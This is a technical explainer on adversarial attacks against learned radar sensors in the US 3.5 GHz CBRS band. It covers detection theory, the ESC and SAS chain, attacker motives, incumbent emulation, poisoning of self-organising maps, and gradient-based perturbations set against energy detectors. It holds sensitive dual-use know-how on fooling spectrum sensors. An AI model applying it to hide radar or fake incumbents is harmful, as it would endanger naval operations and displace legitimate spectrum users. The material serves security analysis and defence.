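# Adversarial Attacks on Learned Spectrum Sensing and the Verification of Sensing Outputs

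## How does a radio decide that a frequency is free?

Dynamic spectrum access lets other radios use a frequency when and where its incumbent, the user with first right to the band, is not using it. Regulators have traditionally reserved each band for one kind of user, such as broadcasters, mobile operators or a navy, but measurement campaigns in several countries found that much of the reserved spectrum is idle at a given time and place. A radio that shares a band in this way is called a secondary user, and it may transmit only when it does not harm the incumbent.

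Television stations stay in one place, so a database of licensed transmitters can show which of their channels are free. Warships move, and navies don't publish their courses, so someone has to measure whether a channel is in use, which engineers call spectrum sensing. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built sensors around neural networks, which are models that learn from examples. These learned sensors beat older detectors in most published comparisons, but a small, deliberate change to the input can change their answer, as it can with neural networks that classify images. A transmitter might make such a change over the air, and a regulator who receives only the report "channel idle" cannot tell from it whether the channel was idle.

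### Noise alone, or noise plus a signal

A receiver always records some noise because its own circuits produce it, so sensing means choosing between two hypotheses. Under H₀, each sample is noise alone, yᵢ = nᵢ. Under H₁, it is signal plus noise, yᵢ = sᵢ + nᵢ. Baduwal and Paudel (2026), in *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band*, give the two standard measures of how well a sensor chooses. The detection probability, P(detection | H₁), is the chance of reporting a signal when one is present, and the false-alarm probability, P(detection | H₀), is the chance of reporting a signal when none is present. The probability of a missed detection is one minus the detection probability.

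The simplest sensor is the energy detector. It averages the power of N samples, T = (1/N) Σ|yᵢ|², and reports a signal when T exceeds a threshold. Suppose the detector takes 1,000 complex samples (each a pair of numbers that gives the strength and phase of the wave at one instant), with Gaussian noise of average power 1 and a Gaussian signal at −10 dB, or one tenth of the noise power. With noise alone, T has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.0316. For a false-alarm probability of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above that mean, at 1.0736. When the signal is present, the mean rises to 1.1 and the standard deviation to 0.0348. The threshold is then 0.76 standard deviations below the mean, so the sensor detects the signal about 78% of the time. This figure assumes that T follows a bell curve; the exact distribution gives 76%.

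A designer can avoid some of those misses. Allowing false alarms 10% of the time raises detection to about 96%. Doubling the number of samples raises it to about 97% while keeping false alarms at 1%.

Longer measurement stops helping once the noise level is uncertain. If the noise is 5% stronger than the designer assumed when setting the threshold, the false-alarm probability in the example jumps from 1% to about 24%. If the noise power can lie anywhere within a 10% range, a signal at −10 dB may look the same as slightly stronger noise, and no amount of averaging will separate them. Engineers call this limit the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. Interference causes the same problem on a larger scale, because the energy detector adds up power from a phone network and a radar without distinguishing between them.

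Other classical detectors use more knowledge about the signal. A matched filter compares the received samples with a template of the expected waveform. It can find very weak signals, but it performs worse when the waveform differs from the template. Cyclostationary detectors look for repetition, such as the regular spacing of radar pulses, but need more computation. Constant-false-alarm-rate detectors still measure energy but adjust the threshold to the surrounding noise, so their accuracy depends on how well they estimate that noise.

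### The 3.5 GHz band

The US band from 3550 to 3700 MHz puts sensing to work at national scale. Naval radars have first right to it. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial radio in the United States, opened the band to other users as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, or CBRS. The rules, in eCFR's *Part 96—Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), the government's online code of regulations, rank users in three tiers:

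- Incumbents, above all federal radars but also some satellite earth stations, come first.
- Priority Access licensees hold 10 MHz channels in the lower 100 MHz of the band, county by county, with at most seven such licences in a county.
- General Authorized Access users hold no such licence and may use whatever the other two tiers leave free, anywhere in the band.

An automated coordinator called the Spectrum Access System (SAS) administers this ranking. Every base station registers its location and equipment with a SAS and may transmit only on the channel and up to the power that the SAS grants. Private companies run these systems, and the market has narrowed. Federated Wireless had about 85% of it in June 2026, and Google will close its own SAS on June 10, 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*).

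A SAS has no general connection to military databases, so it relies on the Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC) to detect radar. The ESC is a network of approved sensors, mostly along the coast, which private operators also run. The rules allow the stronger class of base station only if an approved ESC exists. These stations may radiate the equivalent of about 50 watts in a 10 MHz channel, compared with 1 watt for the weaker class.

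Suppose a ship off San Diego switches on its radar. The pulses reach an antenna on the shore, the sensor turns them into samples, and its detection algorithm chooses H₁ for the radar's channels. The ESC notifies the SAS that a federal signal is present. The ESC may not store or pass on more about the ship's position or movements than the SAS needs. The SAS activates the Dynamic Protection Area (DPA) for that stretch of water, a zone where CBRS devices must give way while it is active. (The FCC's rules use the broader term "protection zone".) Within 300 seconds of the ESC's message, the SAS must confirm that it has suspended the affected base stations or moved them to another unoccupied frequency. Phones and other user devices have 10 seconds to follow an instruction from their base station.

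The rules also let a SAS act on other notice of federal use. Without such notice, an error at the sensor reaches the base station uncorrected, because no later step in this chain measures the radar again.

The two kinds of error harm different people. After a missed detection, base stations keep transmitting on the radar's frequency and the navy suffers the interference. A false alarm needlessly takes a channel away from commercial users, including rural broadband providers, factories and companies with private networks. The detection threshold determines how the harm is split between these groups. According to Baduwal and Paudel, the FCC demands a high detection probability from ESC sensors but sets no strict limit on false alarms, which gives an operator seeking approval good reason to err on the side of reporting radar. Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to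 agree, though poorly synchronised sensors may then miss a real radar. An attacker may also want to cause either kind of error.

Sensing also restricts commercial users even when every answer is right. An ESC sensor can detect faint radar only when there is little other radio noise around it, so CBRS caps the combined noise and interference around each sensor at −109 dBm/MHz, a tiny fraction of a milliwatt. *Finding Waldo in the CBRS Band* (Soltani, Chaudhary and colleagues) describes the resulting "whisper zones", where base stations near a sensor must keep their power down even when no ship is present. A sensor that could find radar under stronger interference would let those zones shrink. Such a sensor may also become more necessary, because stronger transmitters would cause more interference. *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports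 that supporters of the band feared disruption from higher permitted power levels or an auction in October 2026.

### What a learned sensor does differently

A learned sensor treats the two hypotheses as two classes. *Spectrum Sensing Based on Deep Learning Classification for Cognitive Radios* (2019) is an early description of this approach, which trains a network to distinguish labeled recordings made with the incumbent present from those made without it.

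The network may take in the raw samples, called I/Q data after the two numbers in each, which keep the full detail of the wave, including its phase. More often the input is a spectrogram, an image with frequency on one axis, time on the other, and brightness showing signal strength. To make one, the sensor cuts the recording into short stretches and computes the energy at each frequency in each one. This takes time and usually discards the phase, but it shows the signals' structure in a form that networks built for photographs can use directly.

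Training starts from random internal numbers. For each labelled example, the network produces a score f between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label l, which is 1 for radar and 0 for no radar. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −[l log f + (1 − l) log(1 − f)], which is small when the score is close to the label and grows steeply as the score approaches the wrong label. An optimiser then shifts the internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss, and repeats this many times. After training, the operator picks a threshold for the score. Like any other sensor, a learned sensor has a detection probability and a false-alarm probability, with the same trade-off between them. There is no formula for calculating these probabilities as there is for the energy detector, so the designers estimate them by counting errors on test recordings.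 The estimates hold only for signals like those in the test.

The advantage over the energy detector comes from the fact that a radar transmits only a small fraction of the time. Soltani and colleagues simulated naval radar pulses half a microsecond long, 20 to a burst, in windows of 20 milliseconds, so the radar transmits for 10 microseconds out of 20,000. Even if each pulse has a hundred times the power of the background, it raises the average power in its part of the spectrum by only about 5%. In the same simulations, the background power varied by a factor of three. An energy detector averaging over the whole window therefore cannot tell such a radar from a busier phone network.

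LTE or 5G phone signals and radar signals look quite different on a spectrogram. The phone signal fills a block at least 5 MHz wide, and the radar appears as a faint mark less than 2 MHz wide inside it. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, slides small filters across the spectrogram and combines their responses, so training can tune it to the shape and arrangement of the energy as well as the amount.

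### How accurate the published detectors are

The best early evidence comes from real coastal recordings. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, Lees, Wunderlich and colleagues compared thirteen detectors for the SPN-43, an air traffic control radar on navy ships (*Deep Learning Classification of 3.5 GHz Band Spectrograms*, 2018). They had 14,739 one-minute spectrograms from San Diego and Virginia Beach, and one of the researchers labelled 4,491 of them by eye. The team had no record of where the ships were, so nobody could check those labels.

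The researchers scored each detector by the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Plain energy detection scored 0.854, and a version that added up energy in step with the radar's rotating antenna scored 0.884. Two learned methods did better. A small three-layer convolutional network scored 0.997, and it detected 97% of the radar signals with its threshold set for 1% false alarms. A linear support vector machine, which is much simpler, scored 0.991, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Two large networks that had done well on photographs scored exactly 0.500, so greater size did not help.

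In individual recordings from the same study, the learned detector and the energy detector made different mistakes. In one, strong emissions from a different radar in the neighbouring band led the energy detector to report an SPN-43 in every channel, while the learned detector correctly reported none. In another, weak emissions from that same kind of radar caused false alarms in several channels from the learned detector and none from the energy detector. A recording that causes no false alarms in a classical detector can therefore mislead a learned one, even if nobody designed it to.

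Later work relied more on artificial signals, partly because real radar recordings are scarce and sensitive. *RF Dataset of Incumbent Radar Signals in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band* (Caromi, Souryal and Hall, 2019) provides synthetic waveforms with random start times and frequencies. NIST then built a set of baseline detectors. *Deep Learning for Radar Signal Detection in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band* (Caromi, Lackpour and colleagues, 2022) tested them on simulated and experimental data, and all of them exceeded the detection requirements for ESC sensors. NIST published the trained models as *Baseline Deep Learning Detectors for Radar Detection*, which anyone can download.

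*DeepRadar* (Sarkar, Buddhikot and colleagues at Nokia, 2021) reported 99% detection when the radar's peak power was 20 dB (100 times) higher than the average interference in each megahertz, and similar accuracy on an off-the-shelf software-defined radio. Using only simulated data, Soltani and colleagues missed no pulses at a lower margin of 17 dB. They used two networks in sequence. The first scans the whole 100 MHz, and the second examines an enlarged view of each signal found.

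Khan, Kulhandjian and Roy (October 2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band*, reported a far larger step, to −5 dB, where the radar's peak power is only about a third of that of the noise and 5G interference around it. They simulated six radar waveforms together with a 5G network and trained one network on spectrograms and another on raw samples. At −5 dB the spectrogram network found 99.5% of the radar signals and the raw-sample network 91.2%. The spectrogram network took 113 milliseconds per decision and the raw-sample network 37, a difference that hardly matters when the SAS has minutes to act. They also tested the networks in a laboratory with three software-defined radios, one sending radar pulses, one sending 5G and one receiving, placed one to eight feet apart. In that test the spectrogram network detected 99.5% of the radar signals and the raw-sample network 88.2%.

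That is strong evidence that 5G interference need not hide a radar from a neural network, but the 25 dB improvement over DeepRadar comes from tests on different radar signals. Judging by their pulse lengths and repetition rates, the six simulated radars transmit between 0.1% and 6% of the time, against 0.05% for the pulses in the work of Soltani and colleagues. A radar that transmits for longer gives any detector more signal to find. The test was also small, as Khan and colleagues had 1,512 simulated signals at each interference level and held back at most 15% of them to test the spectrogram network. A detection rate of 99.5% therefore amounts to about one missed radar, and a true rate somewhat below 99% could easily produce the same count. Some of the paper's figures also disagree. The accuracy of the raw-sample network at −5 dB is 92.89% in the text but 96.54% in the table of results.

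*PERFECT* (Khan, Baduwal and colleagues, May 2026) addresses a different practical problem, which is that sensors in different places encounter different radars. Five simulated sensors trained a shared network without exchanging recordings, and it reached 99% detection. However, this network has a narrower task than the others. It raises an alarm only when a radar and a commercial signal overlap in time and frequency, and it puts a radar on an otherwise empty channel in the same class as no radar. That is sensible for spotting interference in progress, but a SAS would need a different detector to determine whether an empty channel is safe to assign.

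### What the deployed sensors run

None of these results show which detection methods the coastal sensors use today. The FCC's rules specify who may operate an ESC, what it must detect and what it must keep confidential. They require it to use "approved methodologies" but don't name an algorithm, so an approved sensor could use a matched filter, a neural network or a combination.

The little other public information gives no firm reason to assume that ESC sensors use neural networks. In announcing the study by Lees and colleagues, NIST contrasted deep learning with a "commonly used, less sophisticated method" of detecting offshore radar. Fierce Network's *NIST taps AI for better radar detection in 3.5 GHz band* added that the research was not expected to affect radar detection in CBRS immediately, though it could inform the commercial development of sensors. Federated Wireless has since announced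 an AI platform for the band, but according to Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies*, the product models how signals spread and helps to allocate capacity, which is a separate task from recognising radar. An attack that works against a published detector is therefore evidence about a kind of sensor that ESC operators could adopt or may already have adopted. Whether it would work against the sensor network that now protects the navy's radars depends on algorithms that the rules do not disclose.

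## Who gains by misleading a spectrum sensor?

False alarms and missed detections benefit different attackers, and hiding a real radar is usually harder than faking one.

### Attackers who need a false alarm

A selfish user can get a channel to itself by making other radios' sensors falsely report an incumbent, because those radios then leave. Khawar (2010), in *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, considers this most likely when two users want a private link.

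A saboteur tries to cause the same error but has no use for the channel. Khawar describes two precautions a saboteur can exploit. Radios wait before using a channel that seems free, and while using it they listen at intervals and leave at once if they detect an incumbent. A single transmitter can keep several bands out of use by imitating an incumbent in one band after another.

Selfish attacks make less sense in CBRS, because the SAS would also move the attacker's own base stations off the radar's channels. Baduwal and Paudel suggest that a General Authorized Access user could send pulse-like interference to force competitors off their frequencies, but they present this as a theoretical risk and report no cases. The attacker might benefit if its own network were elsewhere in the band. ESC sensors typically monitor 3550 to 3650 MHz, where Priority Access licensees also have their channels.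 A user in the top 50 MHz would keep its frequency while licensees lost theirs, although some of them might then move into the same 50 MHz and crowd it.

### Attackers who need a missed detection

A hostile navy might want to disrupt an American ship's radar. It could jam the radar directly, but the ship's crew could then look for the jammer. If it instead made the coastal sensor miss the radar, commercial base stations would unknowingly interfere with it.

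Hiding a radar is difficult because the attacker must keep succeeding. According to a technical memorandum from the NTIA, the agency that manages the US government's use of spectrum, the sensor detects individual bursts of pulses, and the system declares a radar present after one or more detections. Suppose that one detection is enough and that an attacker can change the sensor's output half the time, independently each time. In ten attempts, the attacker has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of causing at least one false detection, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of hiding ten real bursts in a row. The gap would be narrower if the system required several detections, or if the attack exploited a constant weakness in the sensor, so that its successes tended to occur together.

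The company that runs the sensors may also gain from a missed detection, because each radar report reduces its customers' access to the band along the coasts. The FCC (2024) lists CommScope, Federated Wireless and Google as approved ESC operators. *Challenges and New Directions in Securing Spectrum Access Systems* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) names the same three among the companies that administer a SAS, whose customers want that access. An ESC is valuable to these companies because it opens the coasts to their customers. Kurt Schaubach, Federated Wireless's technology chief, told RCR Wireless that a company without an ESC cannot effectively give licensees full access across the country.

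An operator has less reason to err on the side of reporting radar once it has its approval, because false alarms then reduce its customers' airtime. In July 2026 Federated Wireless openly asked the regulator for an emergency waiver of the rules that protect incumbents, according to the FCC (2026). Neither the request nor the overlap between the two businesses is evidence of tampering.

Someone who transmits without permission wants the sensor to miss their own signal rather than the incumbent's. One way is to transmit very faintly. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, review the theory of such covert communication, including its square-root law. When the channel is known perfectly, the number of bits a transmitter can hide grows no faster than the square root of the number of times it uses the channel, so using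 the channel 100 times as often hides only about 10 times as many bits. A real observer is less sure of the noise level, which lets the transmitter hide more, just as it lets a weak radar signal go undetected below the SNR wall. ESC sensors look only for radar, so enforcement monitors are a greater threat to a hidden transmitter in CBRS.

### Where an attacker can get in

An outsider can reach a sensor most easily through the air. An evasion attack, which changes the input of an already trained model, needs only a transmitter within range. However, Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* that a radio attacker can only add a signal to whatever else reaches the sensor, not edit the input directly as with an image file. The added signal also changes on the way. The attacker receives different signals than the sensor does and cannot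 see the sensor's output. In CBRS, it could try to infer that output by watching whether base stations leave a channel, but they may leave minutes later or for other reasons.

The kind of attack also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker can prepare a white-box attack, which uses the model's parameters, against NIST's published baseline detectors. If the model is undisclosed, the attacker has to work from its observed behaviour (a black-box attack), often by training a surrogate model to imitate it.

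An attacker can also use a poisoning attack, which corrupts the examples from which a model learns so that the finished model makes errors without further interference. In the related Trojan attack, the attacker hides a trigger, such as a small phase shift, in a few examples and gives them false labels. The model then works normally until the attacker transmits a signal containing the trigger. When radios train a shared model, an attacker has more places to tamper with the training. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who controls several participating radios, which may be fake or hijacked. This attacker may want channels always reported as busy, to block other users, or always as free, to cause collisions with the incumbent.

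An intruder could also alter the sensor's hardware or software. Khawar notes that the software of such radios needs protection both during download and after installation. The operator already has this access, so it could raise the detection threshold instead of designing a signal to mislead the sensor, though it would risk penalties if the regulator found out. Finally, an attacker can falsify the sensor's report without altering the sensor itself. Shi, Xiao and colleagues regard false reports as a big threat to the ESC.

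### Imitating the incumbent

Primary user emulation, the best-known early attack on sensing, requires no machine learning. A transmitter copies the incumbent's signal so that other radios give way to it. Chen, Park and colleagues identified this attack and falsified reports as serious threats to radios that sense together.

The type of detector determines how closely an attacker must copy the incumbent's signal. Khawar describes radios that can recognise one another's signals and treat any other energy as the incumbent's. Almost any unfamiliar signal will fool them. To fool a cyclostationary detector, the attacker has to reproduce the repeating pattern in the incumbent's signal. A more precise detector doesn't solve the problem, because a matched filter responds as strongly to a perfect copy as to the original.

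Chen, Park and Reed (2008), in *Defense against Primary User Emulation Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks*, therefore proposed checking where the signal comes from. They took the incumbents to be television stations, whose tower locations are known. A network of small sensors measures the signal's strength at many points, smooths out local fluctuations and locates the peak, which should lie near the transmitter. If the peak is far from every licensed tower, the signal is probably a copy. An attacker could transmit from beside a tower, but a hand-held radio's signal would fade within a short distance, while a television signal carries for many kilometres.

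Later defences also relied on a trusted reference. Chandrashekar and Lazos used helper nodes at fixed positions to authenticate the incumbent's signal, and *Securing cognitive radio networks against primary user emulation attacks* (2015) proposed a two-level check assisted by a database.

Warships don't publish their positions, so the apparent source of a radar signal can't be checked against them. Location still helps a little, since a naval radar should not appear to be inland. ESC antennas usually face the sea, which weakens signals sent from inland but not those sent from a boat.

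Checking the waveform more strictly risks dismissing real radars as fakes. Baduwal and Paudel cite a campaign that recorded more than 223,000 radar pulses near 3570 MHz. The pulses varied in strength by more than 40 dB, a factor of 10,000, and their timing was not always consistent. The sensitivity requirement also helps an imitator. An ESC must detect radar with 99% probability within 60 seconds, even at −89 dBm/MHz (about a trillionth of a watt per megahertz), so a fake signal can be just as faint.

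### Teaching a classifier the wrong boundary

Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, warned that an attacker can teach devices that learn from their environment. Clancy and Khawar (2009), in *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*, described such an attack on a self-organising map, a neural network that groups signals without needing labels. They found that an attacker could temporarily manipulate its signals and make other radios permanently mistake it for the incumbent. Khawar's thesis gives the mathematics and a fuller set of simulations.

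The map is a grid of neurons, each with its own set of weights. The radio reduces every signal to a few features, such as its standard deviation over time, and finds the neuron whose weights are closest to them. That neuron's weights move a fraction of the way towards the signal's features, and its neighbours' weights move by half that fraction. Over time the neurons cluster around common kinds of signal, and the radio uses the gaps between clusters to separate incumbents from other users. The map keeps updating while in use, so every signal the radio receives is also training data.

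The attack moves one neuron at a time across the boundary between the incumbent's group and the other users' group. For example, three neurons in a row might sit at 3, 5.2 and 7 on a single feature, with the first in the incumbent's group and the last in the other users' group. The middle neuron is closer to 7, so it belongs with the other users. The attacker then sends a signal at 4.2. The middle neuron is the closest to it and moves halfway there, to 4.7, while the outer two move a quarter of the way, to 3.3 and 6.3. The middle neuron is now 1.4 from the incumbent's neuron and 1.6 from the other users' neuron, so it has changed groups. By repeating this, the attacker can shift the boundary until its ordinary signal falls on the incumbent's side.

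Khawar simulated the attack by adding "chaff" signals to 600 genuine ones from an incumbent, ordinary users and an attacker. The radio had to sort them all into two groups, incumbent and other. Placing chaff along a line between the incumbent's signals and the attacker's had no effect when the attacker's signals were close to those of ordinary users. When the three kinds of signal were about equally far apart, chaff raised the rate at which the radio mistook the attacker for the incumbent from 42% to 75% with a hierarchical grouping method, but only from 35% to 36% with K-means, another common method. The rates were high even without chaff because a radio with only two groups has to merge two of the three kinds of signal, and by chance it would put the attacker with the incumbent about a third of the time.

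Concentrating the chaff at one distant point raised the rate further, to 98% with the hierarchical method and 100% with K-means, but K-means then also mistook every ordinary user for an incumbent. That confusion would help a saboteur, but a selfish user gains nothing if its rivals get the same priority. The line of chaff served a selfish user better with the hierarchical method, where the share of ordinary users mistaken for incumbents fell from 30% to 16%. It also took many transmissions. In another set of runs, 200 chaff signals raised the attacker's rate only from 44% to 52%, and 600 raised it to 81%.

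Khawar suggested defending against the attack by estimating the number of groups instead of fixing it at two, and checking the result against known signals. The attack would not work as it stands on a detector that learns from labelled recordings and then stays fixed, which is the usual design in CBRS research. It would become relevant again if an operator retrained its sensors on whatever they picked up at the coast.

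### Jamming, imitation and perturbation

Papers on these attacks sometimes use different names for the same thing, so it helps to ask what the attacker's signal must do when it reaches the sensor. Let y be what the sensor would receive without the attack, and let a be the signal the attacker adds. The sensor then receives y + a.

- Jamming depends on power. The added signal must be strong enough to bury the radar, or to make an empty channel look occupied to an energy detector. Its shape matters much less.
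- Imitation depends on likeness. The added signal must have the incumbent's pulse length, repetition and other features, as far as the detector checks them. It can be as weak as a distant radar, and it causes false alarms.
- Perturbation depends on the particular model. The added signal must push the score f(y + a) across the threshold while staying small, and it can cause either error. The attacker computes it from the model or a surrogate.

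By the definitions above, the attack in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019), for example, is jamming aimed at a sensor, although the paper describes it as an adversarial perturbation. The attacker transmitted while the radio was listening so that an idle channel looked busy. The attacker used machine learning to choose when to transmit. The shape of the signal played no part, and the sensor's neural network used only ten power readings.

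An attacker might try to cause the same false alarm as an imitator by sending a low-power signal on an empty channel that only the neural network classes as radar. This attack is harder to categorize. Sagduyu and colleagues distinguish spoofing, which creates a signal from scratch, from evasion, which adds a perturbation to a real one. By that distinction, the attack would probably be spoofing, but a receiver always picks up some noise, so the attacker is adding to something even on an empty channel.

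A better test is to give the same recording to a different kind of detector. If a matched filter for radar pulses also responds, and an engineer can see a radar on the spectrogram, the attack is imitation. If both find only noise, the attack is perturbation, because the result depends on where training put the network's decision boundary. Some signals fall in between, such as pulses of the right length with the wrong spacing.

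As a defence, a second detector of a different design could expose a perturbation, but it would also classify a good imitation as genuine. Checking where the signal comes from could expose both.

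## How can a small added signal change a neural network's answer?

A neural network computes its score from hundreds or thousands of input numbers. An attacker who knows how each number affects the score can shift every number slightly so that all the shifts push the score the same way, and the small effects add up. Random noise of the same power raises the score at some inputs and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out.

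### The weakest perturbation that works

When the incumbent transmits, the attacked sensor receives s + a + n, which is the incumbent's signal, the perturbation and the noise. It reports a signal if the score of this sum reaches a threshold τ. The inputs that score exactly τ form the decision boundary, and the attacker wants to cross it with as little power as possible. For a missed detection, the attacker has to solve this problem:

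minimise ‖a‖² subject to f(s + a + n) < τ

Here ‖a‖² is the energy of the perturbation, the sum of the squares of its numbers. For a false alarm, s is zero and the score has to reach τ instead of falling below it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) states the attack on a radio classifier in essentially this form. It measures the perturbation by its energy because a radio attacker needs more transmit power to send a stronger perturbation.

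Sadeghi and Larsson also proposed two ratios that most later papers use. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is its power divided by the signal's power. In decibels, PNR = PSR + SNR. If a signal is 10 dB above the noise and the perturbation is 20 dB below the signal, the perturbation is 10 dB below the noise. They regard a perturbation as nearly imperceptible when it is no stronger than the noise. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (2024), Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler instead treat a perturbation as hidden if it is more than 10 dB below the signal, because an earlier method could detect interference at that level.

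For a pulsed radar, the PSR depends heavily on the period over which power is averaged. Soltani and colleagues simulate a radar that transmits 0.05% of the time, so its peak power is 33 dB above its average power. A continuous perturbation 20 dB below the pulses would still carry 20 times as much energy as the radar signal.

### Following the gradient

It is difficult to find the smallest perturbation that changes a deep network's answer, so attackers usually set a limit on the perturbation and look for the one within it that raises the loss most. They use the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each input number, to decide how to alter the input. Training also uses a gradient, but it adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, while the attacker leaves those numbers fixed.

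The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

a = ε · sign(∇L(y, l))

Here y is the signal without the attack, l is its correct label, L is the loss, and ε is the limit. Each input number moves up or down by exactly ε, depending on the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that number, so the perturbation has the same strength at every sample. This suits a real transmitter because amplifiers distort signals with high peaks (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023, *AIR*).

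Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the slopes after each one:

aₜ₊₁ = Π[aₜ + α · sign(∇L(y + aₜ, l))]

The operation Π cuts the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025), which attacks learned detectors that use several antennas, divides the limit evenly among the steps. The cut allows larger steps, but they don't always make the attack stronger. With a limit of 0.15, Zhang and colleagues got the strongest attack from steps of 0.1, and steps of 0.2 or 0.3 did less damage.

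The value of ε means little unless the signal strength is also known. In the two datasets Zhang and colleagues used, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal corresponded to an ε of about 0.25 in one and 0.002 in the other.

### Why alignment is worth 27 dB

A linear model shows how much an attacker gains over random noise. It multiplies each input number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b, so its score is w·y + b. Suppose the input is 256 complex samples, or 512 real numbers, and the perturbation has energy E.

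An attacker with energy E can move the score furthest, by ‖w‖√E, by making the perturbation proportional to the weights. Random noise with the same energy has a variance of E/512 in each of the 512 numbers, so it typically moves the score by ‖w‖√(E/512). The aligned perturbation moves the score √512, or about 22.6, times as far. Noise would need 512 times the power, or about 27 dB more, to have the same effect.

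Suppose a radar signal's score exceeds the threshold by five times the shift that noise typically causes, so that noise alone would almost never hide the signal. An aligned perturbation can reach the boundary with 5/22.6 of the noise's amplitude, which is 5% of the noise power, or a PNR of −13 dB. The aligned perturbation's power advantage over noise grows with the length of the input and reaches 33 dB for 1,024 complex samples. The fast gradient sign method is slightly less efficient than the aligned perturbation because it changes every input number by the same amount, whatever its weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, the loss is about 2 dB.

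A matched filter with a known template is also linear, so it gives an aligned signal the same gain over noise. But its weights have the shape of the incumbent's signal, so the incumbent benefits from the gain as much as the attacker does. Let c be the correlation between the weights and the incumbent's signal, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. To cancel the signal's contribution to the score, the attacker needs c² times the signal's energy. Against a matched filter, the attacker has to send an inverted copy of the signal at full energy. Against a model with a correlation of 0.1, 1% of the signal's energy (a PSR of −20 dB) is enough.

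Such a model could still do well in ordinary tests if the signals were strong enough, so test accuracy is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can fool it. Zhang and colleagues found an example among neural networks that distinguish simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. Without an attack, their convolutional network was right 97% of the time, and their three recurrent networks, which process samples in sequence, were right about 91% of the time. Once ε exceeded 0.1, the convolutional network was the least accurate of the four.

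### Where the linear picture fails

In a deep network, the slopes change as the input changes. A direction that raises the loss at first may soon stop doing so, so recalculating it usually helps. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) applies both methods to raw radio samples and attributes the greater effect of projected gradient descent to this repeated search. The damage also does not keep growing in proportion to the perturbation. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy levelled off when ε rose above 0.2. The 27 dB figure is therefore a guide to the size of the effect, and a real network may be easier or harder to fool.

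A linear model also has a single best direction, whatever the sensor receives. For a deep network, the best direction depends on the recording, including its noise, which no outside transmitter can know in advance. Attackers can get around this with a universal perturbation, one fixed signal that works on many inputs. Sadeghi and Larsson calculated the gradients for a sample of inputs and took the direction that accounted for most of the variation among them. The more similar the gradients are, the better this works.

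If a sensor uses spectrograms, an attacker can calculate how to change the image but then has to find a radio wave that produces the altered version. Many altered images don't correspond exactly to any wave.

### Adding energy cannot normally hide energy

According to Khan and colleagues, conventional radar sensing in shared bands relies on energy detectors, so it matters whether the same attacker could fool those too. With an attack, the detector's average becomes the energy of the original signal and noise, plus the energy of the perturbation, plus a cross term that depends on how the waves line up. If the perturbation is unrelated to the signal and noise, the cross term averages to about zero and the detector's average rises.

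When set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the energy detector in the opening example detects a signal 10 dB below the noise about 78% of the time. Adding an unrelated perturbation as strong as the signal raises the detection rate to more than 99.9%. On an empty channel, the same perturbation raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 78%. An outsider can therefore easily make this detector report an absent radar, but adding such a perturbation when a radar is present only makes detection more likely.

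Hiding the radar would require cancelling it with an inverted copy of its wave. At 3.6 GHz, one wavelength is 8.3 cm. If a copy of equal strength is misaligned by more than a sixth of a wavelength, or 1.4 cm, the combined signal is stronger than the radar signal alone.

A learned sensor has no such protection, because added energy can raise or lower its score depending on where in the spectrogram the energy falls. But an outside attacker who cannot match the radar's phase can still, on average, only brighten the spectrogram, so the radar's mark stays visible. The attacker therefore has to add other marks that make the network misclassify the spectrogram.

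Many digital experiments assume a far more powerful attacker, who knows every number the receiver recorded, including the noise. That attacker could also defeat the energy detector. Reducing every recorded value by 1.2% would bring a typical window with a signal down to the threshold, and that change is 38 dB below the noise. Such experiments therefore can't establish that learned sensors are more fragile than energy detectors. Universal perturbations are better evidence because the attacker prepares them without seeing the recording.

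A good objection to the comparison is that few practical detectors can rely on a fixed threshold, because the noise level is uncertain. *SpectrumFM* (2025), a paper on a large model for managing spectrum, gives this uncertainty as a reason for turning to learned detectors. A constant-false-alarm-rate detector may estimate the noise from neighbouring frequencies, and an attacker can transmit there to raise the estimate, which raises the threshold in proportion.

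In the example above, extra noise at a tenth of the normal level would raise the threshold from 1.0736 to 1.181. Detection would fall from 78% to about 1%, even though the attacker would add nothing to the radar's channel and wouldn't need to know the radar signal's phase. The claim that adding energy can't cause a missed detection is therefore true only for detectors with a fixed threshold.

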